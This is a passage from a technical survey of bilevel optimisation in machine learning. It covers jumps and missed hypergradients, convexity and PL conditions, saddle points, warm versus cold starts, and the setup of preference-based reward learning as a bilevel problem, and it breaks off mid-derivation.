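Smooth objectives don't make a bilevel problem tractable either. Bolte and colleagues show that two infinitely differentiable objectives are enough to make $\phi$ equal to almost any *lower semicontinuous* function, one that may jump but takes the lower value wherever it does. Their proof uses Hassler Whitney's theorem that every closed set is the zero set of some smooth function. For a finite $h$ of this kind, choose a smooth $g$ that is zero where $y\ge h(x)$ and positive everywhere else, and let $f=y$.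 Every $y\ge h(x)$ is then an inner solution, and under the optimistic convention we take the smallest, so $\phi(x)=h(x)$. Minimising $\phi$ is therefore as hard as minimising $h$, which can be as irregular as lower semicontinuity allows.

Requiring the inner problem to be convex rules out little. Bolte and colleagues prove that polynomial bilevel problems with convex inner objectives can still produce any piecewise polynomial $\phi$, with any number of jumps.

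### How a convex inner problem causes a jump

A standard example, which Chen and colleagues take from a 1987 paper by Lucchetti, Mignanego and Pieri, has

$$f(x,y)=x^2+y^2,\qquad g(x,y)=xy,\qquad 0\le y\le1.$$

For positive $x$, $g$ is smallest at $y=0$, so $\phi(x)=x^2$. For negative $x$, $g$ is smallest at $y=1$, so $\phi(x)=x^2+1$. As $x$ approaches 0, $\phi$ tends to 0 from the right and to 1 from the left. At $x=0$, every $y$ is an inner solution, and the optimistic convention gives $\phi(0)=0$.

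The hypergradient is $2x$ on both sides of the jump, so it does not reflect the jump. Gradient descent from $x=-1$ with step size 0.1 multiplies $x$ by 0.8 at each step. After 30 steps, $x$ is about −0.0012 and the hypergradient is about −0.0025, so the algorithm appears to have converged. But $\phi$ is still just above 1, and moving $x$ to just above zero would reduce it to almost 0.

The jump happens because $g$ has no curvature in $y$. Adding $0.05y^2$ to $g$ gives it a curvature of 0.1. The inner solution is then $y=-10x$ for $x$ between −0.1 and 0, so it falls continuously from 1 to 0. This replaces the cliff in $\phi$ with a steep slope that gradient descent can follow if its steps are small enough. With less curvature, the slope is steeper and the steps must be smaller.

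Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the set of inner solutions is always nonempty, closed and bounded, then $\phi$ is continuous for every continuous $f$ exactly when that set varies continuously with $x$.

### A hypergradient that algorithms cannot find

A *strictly convex* objective has at most one minimum, but its curvature can be arbitrarily small. Chen and colleagues construct a strictly convex inner problem with a well-defined hypergradient that most bilevel algorithms would fail to detect. Suppose an algorithm makes $T$ outer updates with $K$ inner steps each. The problem has $q=2TK$ inner variables and one outer variable:

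$$g(y)=\tfrac18\left(y_1-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt q}\right)^2+\tfrac18\sum_{j=1}^{q-1}(y_{j+1}-y_j)^2,\qquad f(x,y)=2\,s(y)\,(x+1)^2.$$

Here $s(y)$ is the sum of $\psi(y_j)$ over the last $q/2$ inner variables, where $\psi(t)$ is $\tfrac12t^2$ near zero and stays bounded for large $t$. The inner objective doesn't depend on $x$, and its solution has every $y_j$ equal to $1/\sqrt q$. Substituting this into $f$ gives $\phi(x)=\tfrac12(x+1)^2$, a parabola with its minimum at $x=-1$.

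Suppose the algorithm starts from $x=0$ and $y=0$. Only the first inner variable has a nonzero gradient, because every other variable already equals its neighbours. The first step moves $y_1$, which gives $y_2$ a nonzero gradient, and each later step reaches one more variable. The outer objective $f$ depends only on the far half of the chain, which the algorithm doesn't reach within its budget. The variables there are still zero, so $f$ and its gradients are zero too, and $x$ never moves. The true hypergradient at $x=0$ is 1, but the algorithm computes 0 every time.

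The proof covers *zero-respecting* algorithms, which leave a variable at zero until they compute a gradient that is nonzero in that position. Chen and colleagues list methods based on implicit differentiation, unrolling and penalties that are all zero-respecting on this problem. The proof does not rule out other algorithms. For example, the inner objective is quadratic, so a direct linear solver would find its minimum immediately. Zero-respecting algorithms can also solve any particular chain with a large enough budget, but for every budget there is a longer chain that they cannot solve.

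Strong convexity only gives a useful guarantee if the curvature isn't too small. The quadratic in the example is strongly convex because it is strictly convex, but its smallest curvature shrinks as the chain grows, so the example is consistent with the guarantees. With 100 outer updates and 10 inner steps per update, the chain has 2,000 variables. Its smallest curvature is about $1.5\times10^{-7}$ and its largest is about 1, so the ratio of largest to smallest, $\kappa$, is about 6.5 million.

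### Strong convexity

When $g$ is strongly convex in $y$ and both objectives are smooth enough, the inner problem has exactly one solution for each $x$, and that solution moves by at most a fixed multiple of any change in $x$. The hypergradient then exists everywhere and changes gradually. The rates given earlier assume these conditions. Finding an *$\epsilon$-stationary point*, where the norm of the hypergradient is below $\epsilon$, takes about $\epsilon^{-2}$ evaluations with exact gradients. With noisy gradients, it takes about $\epsilon^{-4}$ using Hessian-vector products or $\epsilon^{-6}$ using gradients alone.

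Gradient-only methods can't close this gap under the standard assumptions. Gu, Wu and Yang (2026) prove in *... Lower Bound for Stochastic NC-SC Bilevel Optimization with First-order Oracles* that every such method needs at least on the order of $\epsilon^{-6}$ evaluations when the gradients at both levels are noisy. The bound covers both randomised and zero-respecting algorithms.

Extra smoothness helps gradient-only methods. In *Optimal Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (2026), Pan and Yang use finite differences of gradients to approximate products with second derivatives, and the approximation is more accurate when $g$ is smoother in $y$. They prove that the best possible rate for smoothness of order $s$ is $\epsilon^{-4-2/s}$. This is $\epsilon^{-6}$ for $s=1$, $\epsilon^{-5}$ for $s=2$ and $\epsilon^{-4.5}$ for $s=4$, and it approaches $\epsilon^{-4}$, the rate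 of methods that use Hessian-vector products, as $s$ grows. To make the hypergradient ten times smaller, a gradient-only method therefore needs a million times as many evaluations when $s=1$ and about 32,000 times as many when $s=4$.

The dependence on $\kappa$ is less settled. For exact gradients, *Lower Complexity Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (Ji, 2025) proves that the number of gradient evaluations needed grows at least as fast as $\kappa^{3/2}$, and Gu and colleagues raise this to $\kappa^2$. Their bound for noisy gradients grows like $\kappa^8$, so a tenfold increase in $\kappa$ raises it by a factor of 100 million. *On the Condition Number Dependency in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Ji and Zhang, 2025) gives a lower bound for exact gradients that known algorithms match, up to logarithmic factors, when the inner objective is quadratic.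 For other inner objectives, a gap remains between the best known algorithms and the lower bounds.

### Stationary points are not global optima

All these rates are for making the hypergradient small, but a small hypergradient doesn't guarantee a good value of $\phi$. In the one-parameter penalty example from the start, the inner problem is strongly convex for every $x\ge0$, and the best penalty weight is $x=1$, where $\phi$ is zero. At $x=100$ the model trains to $y\approx0.01$, and $\phi$ is about 0.120, almost as bad as with no penalty. But the hypergradient there is only about 0.00005, because making a very large penalty slightly larger has almost no effect. An algorithm with a tolerance of 0.0001 would therefore stop at $x=100$.

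If $\phi$ is convex, every exact stationary point is a global minimum. *Lower Bounds and Accelerated Algorithms for Bilevel Optimization* gives rates for this case and proves that bilevel problems are harder than min-max problems of the same type. When both $\phi$ and $g$ are strongly convex, they are harder by at least a factor of $1/\sqrt{\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of $g$ in $y$. But $\phi$ is hard to make convex, because its convexity depends on how the inner solution changes with the outer variable. In the penalty example, $f$ is convex and $g$ is convex in $y$, yet $\phi$ is not convex.

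### Uniform convexity

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity*, study inner problems that lie between strong and ordinary convexity. For some exponent $p\ge2$ and constant $\mu>0$, they require

$$g(x,y_2)\ge g(x,y_1)+\nabla_yg(x,y_1)^\top(y_2-y_1)+\frac{\mu}{p}\|y_2-y_1\|^p.$$

With $p=2$ this is strong convexity. A larger $p$ allows $g$ to be flatter near its minimum, where the Hessian may even be zero.

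One example from Wu and colleagues is $g=\tfrac14y^4-y\sin x$ with $f=y^3$, where $p=4$. The inner gradient is $y^3-\sin x$, so $y^*(x)$ is the cube root of $\sin x$ and $\phi(x)=\sin x$. At $x=0$ the inner solution has infinite slope and the Hessian $3y^2$ is zero, so the usual implicit formula is undefined. But $\phi$ is smooth, with derivative $\cos x$. They recover this derivative by differentiating with respect to $y^{p-1}$ instead of $y$. With $u=y^3$, the inner gradient is $u-\sin x$ and the outer objective is $u$. Both have derivative 1 in $u$, so the modified formula gives $\cos x\times1\times1=\cos x$.

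The example also shows that $f$ must be flat where $g$ is flat. If the outer objective were $y$ instead of $y^3$, $\phi$ would be the cube root of $\sin x$, which has infinite slope at $x=0$. Wu and colleagues therefore assume that the derivative of $f$ with respect to $y^{p-1}$ exists and is bounded.

This generality requires many more evaluations as $p$ grows. Their algorithm, UniBiO, needs about $\epsilon^{-5p+6}$ evaluations of noisy gradients and second-derivative products, which is $\epsilon^{-4}$ for $p=2$, $\epsilon^{-9}$ for $p=3$ and $\epsilon^{-14}$ for $p=4$. Nobody knows whether these rates are the best possible for $p$ above 2. Running the algorithm also requires knowing $p$ in advance, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic.

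UniBiO was tested on a text classifier whose training data had 10% of the labels changed at random. The outer variables were weights, one for each training example. UniBiO gave higher accuracy than the rival methods on both training and test data. However, the classifier was a three-layer recurrent network, whose training loss isn't convex, so the result is evidence that the algorithm works in practice rather than a test of the theory.

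### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition doesn't require convexity. It requires that

$$\|\nabla_yg(x,y)\|^2\ge2\mu\big(g(x,y)-g^*(x)\big)$$

for some $\mu>0$, where $g^*(x)$ is the lowest inner loss. The gradient can only be zero at a global minimum, so gradient descent with a suitable step size can't get stuck elsewhere. There may be many global minima, as there are in networks with more parameters than data.

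The PL condition on $g$ is not enough to make $\phi$ differentiable. In a counterexample from Chen and colleagues, $g=\tfrac12y_2^2$ and $f=xy_1$, with both inner variables between 0 and 1. Minimising $g$ fixes $y_2$ at 0 but leaves $y_1$ free. The optimistic convention sets $y_1$ to 0 when $x$ is positive and to 1 when $x$ is negative, so $\phi(x)=\min(x,0)$, which is not differentiable at 0.

Chen and colleagues therefore assume, following earlier work by Kwon and others, that $g+\sigma f$ satisfies the PL condition with the same $\mu$ for every small $\sigma\ge0$. Together with smoothness assumptions, this makes $\phi$ differentiable, and the penalty algorithm F2BA finds an $\epsilon$-stationary point at the following rates, up to logarithmic factors:

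- about $\epsilon^{-2}$ evaluations with exact gradients
- about $\epsilon^{-4}$ when only the gradients of $f$ are noisy
- about $\epsilon^{-6}$ when both are noisy.

These bounds have the same powers of $\epsilon$ as those for gradient-only methods under strong convexity, so allowing many minima barely worsens the dependence on $\epsilon$. However, the bounds grow steeply with $\kappa$, as $\kappa^4$ with exact gradients and as $\kappa^{12}$ when both gradients are noisy.

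The assumption about $g+\sigma f$ is stronger than it looks. Let $y$ and $y'$ be two inner solutions for the same $x$. The gradient of $g$ is zero at $y$, so the PL condition for $g+\sigma f$ gives

$$\sigma^2\|\nabla_yf(x,y)\|^2\ge2\mu\sigma\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big).$$

Dividing by $\sigma$ and letting $\sigma$ go to zero shows that $f(x,y)$ can't exceed $f(x,y')$. The same argument works with $y$ and $y'$ exchanged, so the two values are equal. The theory therefore applies to problems with many inner solutions only if the outer objective has the same value at all of them. The earlier example, in which training rewards candid and flattering answers equally but candid ones score better on the outer objective, violates this assumption.

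Whether neural networks satisfy even the basic PL condition depends on the network and the loss. Chen and colleagues cite work that uses it to prove convergence for some kinds of network, including overparameterised ones. But it can fail even for the usual classification loss on one correctly classified example, $\log(1+e^{-y})$, where $y$ is the model's margin. As $y$ grows, the loss approaches zero, but the squared gradient shrinks much faster, so no positive $\mu$ works for every $y$. *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the PL condition is too restrictive for general nonconvex training, which can have flat regions, saddle points and poor local minima.

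### When stationary inner points are not minima

Many algorithms for nonconvex inner problems only look for a $y$ where the inner gradient is zero. Under the PL condition this is enough, because such a point is a global minimum. Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show what can go wrong without it:

$$f(x,y)=(x-2)^2+y^2,\qquad g(x,y)=\tfrac14y^4-\tfrac12xy^2.$$

The inner gradient is $y(y^2-x)$. For positive $x$ it is zero at $y=0$ and $y=\pm\sqrt x$. The curvature $3y^2-x$ is negative at $y=0$, which is a local maximum, and positive at the other two, which are the global minima. For $x\le0$ the only solution is $y=0$.

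If we accept any stationary inner point, the best choice is $x=2$ and $y=0$, where $f$ is zero. But a model trained with $x=2$ would leave $y=0$ after the slightest disturbance and settle at $y=\pm\sqrt2$, where $f$ is 2. Using the true inner solutions, $\phi(x)=(x-2)^2+x$ for positive $x$. This is smallest at $x=1.5$, where $y=\pm\sqrt{1.5}$ and $\phi=1.75$. With the shortcut, we would therefore expect a perfect result that training can't produce, and choose a worse $x$. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the four existing methods they tried all ended at $y=0$ from both starting points.

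Their algorithm, PROBE, looks for a *second-order stationary point*, where the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative curvature. Each round has three steps:

1. Run gradient descent on $g$. When the gradient becomes small, save the current $y$, add a little random noise and continue for a set number of steps. If the loss hardly falls, return the saved point. If it falls, keep going.
2. Solve $(H+\mu I)v=\nabla_yf$ with conjugate gradients, where $\mu$ is the damping.
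3. Update $x$ using the resulting estimate of the hypergradient.

Without the noise, gradient descent that starts exactly at $y=0$ stays there. With $x=2$ and a step size of 0.1, if noise moves $y$ to 0.01, $y$ grows by about 20% per step at first and passes 1 after 27 steps.

Over the rounds, PROBE reduces the damping and spends more steps on the inner problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the squared norm of the damped hypergradient plus the inner tolerance falls like $T^{-2/5}$ over $T$ rounds. The inner points are approximately second-order stationary, so they are close to local minima if every saddle point is *strict*, meaning it has a direction of negative curvature. The inner solution may still be a poor local minimum, and as before, the result for $x$ is only a stationary point.

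PROBE makes weaker assumptions, but its bound requires much more computation. Bringing the norm of the damped hypergradient below $\epsilon$ takes about $\epsilon^{-5}$ rounds under this bound. The number of inner steps in round $t$ grows like $t^{8/5}$, so the total is about $\epsilon^{-13}$ inner gradient steps, compared with $\epsilon^{-2}$ evaluations under the stronger PL assumption. This comparison is rough because the two results measure progress differently.

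### PROBE on a language model

Zhang and colleagues also used PROBE to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. They divided HelpSteer, a collection of prompts and rated responses, into high-quality and low-quality sets. The outer variables were the weights of the two sets, and the inner problem fine-tuned a small number of added parameters on the weighted data. The outer objective was the loss on high-quality validation examples. Each method was allowed 20,000 iterations, which PROBE divided into 100 rounds of 200 inner steps. Zhang and colleagues repeated each experiment five times.

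PROBE reached a low validation loss faster than any of the other four methods tested. MEHA and SUN-DSBO-SE also reached low losses, but GALET and Shen and colleagues' penalty method did not converge on the outer problem. PROBE did better with more inner steps per round, and worse when Zhang and colleagues replaced its noisy inner search with plain gradient descent.

They attribute these differences to saddle points, but their results don't establish this. Plain gradient descent reached a lower inner loss but a higher outer loss. If it had been stuck at a saddle point, we would expect a higher inner loss, because the loss could still be reduced from there. (The inner loss also depends on the data weights, which complicates the comparison.) Ordinary training on random batches is noisy too, which can help it leave saddle points without a special procedure. GALET was also limited to five inner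 steps per round because longer runs caused numerical errors. Like the data-selection tests in earlier sections, this one had only two weights to learn and an obvious right answer.

As a check, Zhang and colleagues ran the same five methods on a digit-recognition task where the inner problem trained only the final linear layer. That problem is convex, so it has no saddle points, and all five methods converged.

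Training only a final linear layer is also a practical way to meet the stronger conditions. With the usual classification loss the inner problem is convex, and adding a squared penalty on the weights makes it strongly convex. Fine-tuning a whole language model is much harder to fit into the theory:

| Condition on the inner problem | What it guarantees | Evaluations to reach an $\epsilon$-stationary point | Does neural-network training meet it? |
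|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth objectives only | Nothing useful, since $\phi$ can jump | No general guarantee | Often, with smooth activations |
| Convex or strictly convex | $\phi$ can still jump, or have a hypergradient that algorithms miss | No general guarantee | Not for deep networks, but a final linear layer can be convex |
| Uniformly convex, exponent $p$ | One solution, and a hypergradient if $f$ is flat where $g$ is | $\epsilon^{-5p+6}$ with noise and second-derivative products | Not for deep networks |
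| Strongly convex | One solution, which moves steadily with $x$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ with exact gradients; with noise, $\epsilon^{-4}$ using Hessian-vector products or $\epsilon^{-6}$ using gradients only | Not for deep networks, but a final linear layer with a squared penalty does |
| PL for $g+\sigma f$ | Possibly many solutions, all equally good for $f$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ with exact gradients, $\epsilon^{-4}$ with noise in $f$ only, $\epsilon^{-6}$ with noise in both | Proofs for some networks cover $g$ alone; unknown for the full condition |
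| Strict saddle points | Approximate local minima | About $\epsilon^{-13}$ inner steps for PROBE, using a damped hypergradient | Proved for problems such as low-rank matrix recovery; unknown for deep networks in general |

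## What happens when the inner problem has many solutions?

When many inner solutions fit the training objective equally well, the outer objective depends both on $x$ and on which solution training reaches, and therefore on where training starts. A value of $x$ that works well under one training procedure can fail badly under another.

### A line of solutions

When a network fits its training data exactly, its parameters satisfy one equation for every number it has to predict. With a million parameters and 50,000 equations, the parameters can typically move in 950,000 independent directions without changing the fit. The inner loss stays at its minimum along these directions, so its curvature there is zero and the Hessian $H$ is singular.

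Two parameters and one equation are enough to show the consequences:

$$g(x,y)=\tfrac12(y_1+y_2-x)^2,\qquad f(x,y)=\tfrac12(y_1-1)^2+\tfrac12y_2^2.$$

We can read this as a model that predicts $a_1y_1+a_2y_2$ for an input $(a_1,a_2)$. Its only training example has input $(1,1)$ and target $x$. One held-out example has input $(1,0)$ and target 1, and the other has input $(0,1)$ and target 0.

Every point on the line $y_1+y_2=x$ is an inner solution. At $x=1$, the solution under the optimistic convention is $(1,0)$, where $f$ is 0. The pessimistic value is infinite, because $f$ grows without limit along the line. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ reaches $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, where $f$ is 0.25, because the two components of the gradient of $g$ are always equal and so $y_1-y_2$ never changes. Vicol and colleagues prove more generally that gradient descent on a convex quadratic, with a suitable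 step size, converges to the solution nearest its starting point.

The hypergradient is ambiguous too. Differentiating $y_1+y_2=x$ gives only the condition that the two components of $dy^*/dx$ add up to 1, so $dy^*/dx$ could be $(\tfrac12+c,\tfrac12-c)$ for any $c$. At $y=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ the gradient of $f$ in $y$ is $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so the implicit formula gives $-c$, which can be any number.

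Vicol and colleagues resolve this by taking the smallest response, which here is $c=0$. They compute it with the *pseudoinverse* $H^{+}$, which inverts $H$ in the directions with curvature and is zero in the flat ones. In the example, this gives the right derivative for training from $(0,0)$, which always ends at $(x/2,x/2)$.

The optimistic convention and gradient descent both give $x=1$ as the best choice, but only because $f$ weights its two terms equally. If the second term counted three times as much, the optimistic choice would still be $x=1$, but training from zero would give $f=0.5$ there, compared with 0.375 at $x=0.5$. Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, object to both classical conventions on these grounds. In hyperparameter tuning, the training process has no access to the validation data, so there is no reason to expect it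 to pick the solution that is best or worst on that data.

### Cold start and warm start

A *cold-start* method resets the inner parameters to the same initial values before each outer step and trains them to convergence. A *warm-start* method continues from the last inner solution, often for only a few steps. Metagradient descent retrains from scratch for each update, whereas the penalty algorithm F2BA uses warm starts. Warm starts are popular because they reach a given accuracy in far fewer inner iterations (*Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, 2026). In Vicol and colleagues' experiments, cold starts needed 1,000 to 10,000 inner steps, which limited the comparison to small models.

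If the inner problem is strongly convex and each inner run converges, the two methods give the same result. Vicol and colleagues study convex quadratics with many minima. A cold start turns these into an ordinary optimisation problem, because the fixed starting point assigns one inner solution to each $x$. They prove that gradient descent with the pseudoinverse hypergradient converges to an $x$ that is optimal for that starting point. If several values of $x$ are optimal and the inner parameters start at zero, it converges to the one nearest the initial $x$.

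With a warm start, the inner solution can depend on every earlier value of $x$. Suppose the two-parameter model should predict 2 for input $(1,0)$ and 3 for input $(0,1)$, and the outer variable is a single training example. Training from zero on the first example gives $(2,0)$. If the outer variable then changes to the second example, a warm start from $(2,0)$ gives $(2,3)$, which fits both examples. Training from zero on the second example instead gives $(0,3)$, which doesn't fit the first.

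### What warm-started parameters retain

Vicol and colleagues tested this effect with *dataset distillation*, where the outer problem designs a tiny synthetic training set to minimise the trained model's loss on a large original one. Their first task was to separate two classes of points arranged in concentric rings, using one synthetic point per class. Two points are too few to represent the rings, and models trained from scratch on them did poorly. During warm-started training, however, the points traced out the boundary between the classes as they moved, and the model trained alongside them had nearly the same loss as one trained on the original data.

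They then distilled 10,000 images of handwritten digits into a single image with an adjustable label that could mix the ten classes. The outer variable had 794 components, and the inner model was a linear classifier. Results were similar for pictures of clothing and for the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on the original data, where random guessing would score about 10%.

| Original data | Synthetic images | Cold start | Warm start | New model trained on the warm-start images |
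|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 30.7% | 90.8% | 12.9% |
| Digits | 10 | 89.1% | 97.5% | 17.1% |
| Clothing | 1 | 33.2% | 88.2% | 7.0% |
| Clothing | 10 | 83.0% | 94.2% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 17.6% | 50.3% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 46.9% | 59.8% | 8.9% |

With one digit image, the cold-start label settled on a mixture of three classes, which is consistent with an accuracy of about 30%. The warm-start label kept changing and covered all ten classes over time. The inner parameters therefore accumulated information about the original data that the final image and label did not contain.

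The outer objective uses the same original data, so the warm-start column measures how much information leaked into the model rather than how well the model generalises. Vicol and colleagues warn that the same leak can make a warm-started model overfit its validation set even with only a few hyperparameters. A few hyperparameters can still pass a lot of information to the model if their values change throughout training.

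### Reusing the outer variable

These results matter most when someone wants to keep the outer variable and discard the model. In another experiment by Vicol and colleagues, the outer variable was a small network that altered training images before they were passed to a classifier. On digits, the warm-started classifier reached 92.8% validation accuracy, compared with 84.9% for a cold start. A new classifier trained with the final image-altering network from the warm-start run reached only 9.2%.

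Retraining doesn't always fail. Vicol and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Luketina and others tuned penalty weights and noise levels with a warm start and found that retraining from scratch worked better than keeping the original model. They suggest that the type of hyperparameter may explain the difference. A penalty weight contains little information about any particular example, whereas a synthetic image or an image-altering network can give the model different information at different times.

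The number of training steps also matters. In the line example, suppose we train from $(0,0)$ for one step of size 0.25. The best $x$ is then 2, because the step lands on $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. If we keep $x=2$ and train to convergence, the model reaches $(1,1)$ and $f$ doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. In *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning*, Ramzi, Ablin and colleagues (2023) prove that, for linear inner updates and quadratic outer losses, changing the number of inner steps afterwards can't reduce the outer training loss if the outer variable is flexible enough. Their experiments with equilibrium models support this. But meta-learning did benefit from extra steps, which they attribute to one outer variable having to serve many tasks.

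In alignment, a reward model or a set of data weights can therefore look good only because of the policy that was trained alongside it. To check for this, researchers can train a new policy from the intended starting point, for the intended number of steps, and evaluate it. Vicol and colleagues' warm-start experiments used small classifiers, so we can't infer from them how large the effect would be for a language model.

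### How approximate hypergradients choose a solution

The damped inverse $(H+\epsilon I)^{-1}$ exists even when $H$ is singular. Vicol and colleagues show that it gives the response of a modified inner problem with an added penalty $\tfrac\epsilon2\|y-y'\|^2$, where $y'$ is the current solution, held fixed. The penalty reduces movement in directions where $g$ has little curvature. Truncating the Neumann series has a similar effect. In the line example, damping changes the hypergradient from $(x-1)/2$ to $(x-1)/(2+\epsilon)$, which shortens the outer step without changing the best $x$.

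When the outer problem also has many solutions, the approximation can decide which one we get. Take

$$g=\tfrac12(y_1-x_1)^2+\tfrac{0.01}{2}(y_2-x_2)^2,\qquad f=\tfrac12(y_1+y_2-2)^2.$$

The inner solution is $y=x$, so any $x$ with $x_1+x_2=2$ is optimal. With exact hypergradients, gradient descent from zero moves both outer variables equally and ends at $(1,1)$. As in the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 0.01, ten Neumann terms with step size 1 capture all of the response to $x_1$ but only 9.6% of the response to $x_2$. With these truncated hypergradients, gradient descent ends at about $(1.83,0.17)$, which gives the same value of $f$ but is further from the starting point.

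Vicol and colleagues found the same pattern when they learned the targets of 13 synthetic points so that a regression would pass through one original point. More Neumann terms or less damping led to smaller targets. Truncated conjugate gradients gave noticeably different targets from either. All these solutions satisfy the outer objective, but they may behave differently on anything it doesn't measure.

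### Select, then differentiate

We can remove the ambiguity by fixing a rule that picks one inner solution for each $x$ and differentiating that solution. Arbel and Mairal's rule is to follow the gradient of $g$ downhill from the current $y$ until it reaches a stationary point, which is an idealised warm start. They prove that the selected solution is differentiable near a local minimum if the solution set keeps its dimension and local shape as $x$ changes. When $y$ is already at the minimum, the pseudoinverse formula gives the derivative. If a small change in $x$ can turn a minimum into a saddle point, the selected solution can jump.

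*Select-then-differentiate* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the optimistic convention. Its main result is that $\phi$ can be differentiable even if there are infinitely many inner solutions, as long as exactly one of them is best for $f$. The line example shows why. At the best point on the line, $\nabla_yf$ is perpendicular to the line, since otherwise we could lower $f$ by moving along it. The unknown part of $dy^*/dx$ points along the line, so it contributes nothing to the hypergradient, which is $(x-1)/2$ whatever $c$ is.

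$\phi$ can be non-differentiable where two inner solutions tie for best. In a simplified version of one of their counterexamples, the inner solutions form the circle $y_1^2+y_2^2=1$ and $f=xy_1+y_2^2$. The best point is $(-1,0)$ for positive $x$ and $(1,0)$ for negative $x$. The two points tie at $x=0$, where $\phi(x)=-|x|$ has a kink.

The proof assumes that $g$ satisfies the PL condition near its minima, that all its minima lie in a bounded region, and that $g$ curves downwards in all directions at every other stationary point. Together these assumptions make the solution set a single connected smooth surface. For the hypergradient to change gradually, $f$ must also curve upwards along the surface at the selected point. These assumptions are in one way weaker than the earlier PL condition on $g+\sigma f$, which forced all inner solutions to be equally good for $f$. However, they rule out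 saddle points, which are common in neural network losses.

Masiha and colleagues' algorithm, HG-MS, repeats four steps:

1. Run $N$ copies of inner training with added noise, so that they spread out over the solution set.
2. Keep the copy with the lowest $f$.
3. Solve $(H+\gamma I)v=\nabla_yf$ at that copy with conjugate gradients, where $\gamma$ is a small damping term.
4. Update $x$ with the resulting hypergradient.

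The amount of computation needed depends on the dimension $k$ of the solution set. Part of the selection error shrinks like $N^{-1/k}$, where $N$ is the number of copies, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many copies if $k=1$, but $10^{10}$ times as many if $k=10$. The bound on the total work is about $\epsilon^{-42-8k}$, which Masiha and colleagues describe as a worst-case guarantee rather than an estimate of running time. For a network with hundreds of thousands of flat directions, the bound provides no practical assurance.

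The language-model experiments use a version that needs much less computation, in which each copy takes a single training step. Masiha and colleagues chose weights for ten sources of mathematical training data and fine-tuned a model with them for one epoch. The table gives accuracy on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. ScaleBiO is an earlier bilevel method for weighting data sources.

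| Model | ScaleBiO | Hypergradient from one copy | HG-MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.2% | 73.8% | 74.9% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 75.7% | 68.5% | 82.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88.4% | 86.8% | 92.6% |

The gains over a single copy on Llama and Gemma are no larger than the sampling error of about 1.1 percentage points. The gains on the two Qwen models are much larger, but all methods shared one random seed, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. HG-MS also had the best score on a harder mathematics test for all four models, and on an instruction-following test for two of three models.

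These results support choosing among several candidate models, but they hardly test the theory, because one training step doesn't bring a model to the solution set. The final fine-tuning also has no step that selects the best solution for $f$, so the weights are optimised for one procedure and used in another. The weights still worked well, which is encouraging because a developer would use a newly fine-tuned model.

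### Optimising over predictions

Many parameter settings produce the same predictions, so another option is to treat the model's prediction function as the inner variable. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2024), in *Functional Bilevel Optimization for Machine Learning*, point out that common losses such as squared error are strongly convex in the predictions even when they aren't in the parameters, so the best prediction function is unique. Their method derives the hypergradient in function space and then uses neural networks to approximate the two functions it needs, so it never inverts the singular Hessian.

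This uniqueness holds only for inputs the training distribution covers. In the line example, the only training input is $(1,1)$, so the predictions for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ remain undetermined. Petrulionyte and colleagues exclude such cases in their theory by limiting how much more often an input can occur in the outer data than in the inner data.

With finite data, the network's inductive bias still affects its predictions between training examples. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) bounds the resulting error for very wide two-layer networks trained with early stopping and squared error at both levels. The bound shrinks as both datasets grow, at a rate limited by the level that learns more slowly. In synthetic experiments outside the proof's setting, the inner and outer test losses were both lowest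 when the networks started from small weights, so the initial weights still affected the solution.

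## How is learning from human preferences written as a bilevel problem, and does solving it help?

In most of the problems so far, the outer objective used a fixed dataset. In repeated RLHF, the inner solution determines the outer data, because people compare the current policy's behaviour. Researchers report better policies when they account for this dependence, but their evidence comes from simulated preferences and doesn't show which part of their methods produces the gains.

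### Comparisons from the current policy

A *trajectory* $\tau$ is a sequence of states and actions, such as a few seconds of a robot's movement. Write $R_x(\tau)$ for the total reward that the reward model gives it. The Bradley–Terry formula applies as before, with $R_x$ in place of the score of a single response. A person compares two trajectories, $z$ records the choice, and the loss $\ell_x(\tau_0,\tau_1,z)$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. In PARL, Chakraborty and colleagues write the problem as

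$$\min_x\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau_0,\tau_1\sim\pi_{y^*(x)}}\big[\ell_x(\tau_0,\tau_1,z)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad y^*(x)=\arg\max_y\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_y}\big[R_x(\tau)\big].$$

The inner problem also discounts later rewards, but the formulas here omit the discounting. The aim is to find a reward that predicts people's choices well, but it only needs to do so on trajectories from the policy that is optimal for that reward.

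Since 2017, the usual procedure has repeated three steps: train a policy on the current reward, ask people to compare its trajectories, and refit the reward model. PEBBLE (2021) and SURF (2022) do this with fewer human judgements. Refitting treats the comparisons as fixed, even though a different reward would have produced different ones. Cournot's two firms likewise treat each other's output as fixed each time they respond to it. The procedure stops when the reward fits the current comparisons and the policy is optimal for that reward, which doesn't necessarily minimise the bilevel objective $\phi$.

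### The two parts of the outer gradient

Let $c$ stand for a whole comparison $(\tau_0,\tau_1,z)$ and $p(c;y)$ for its probability when the policy has parameters $y$. The outer objective is then

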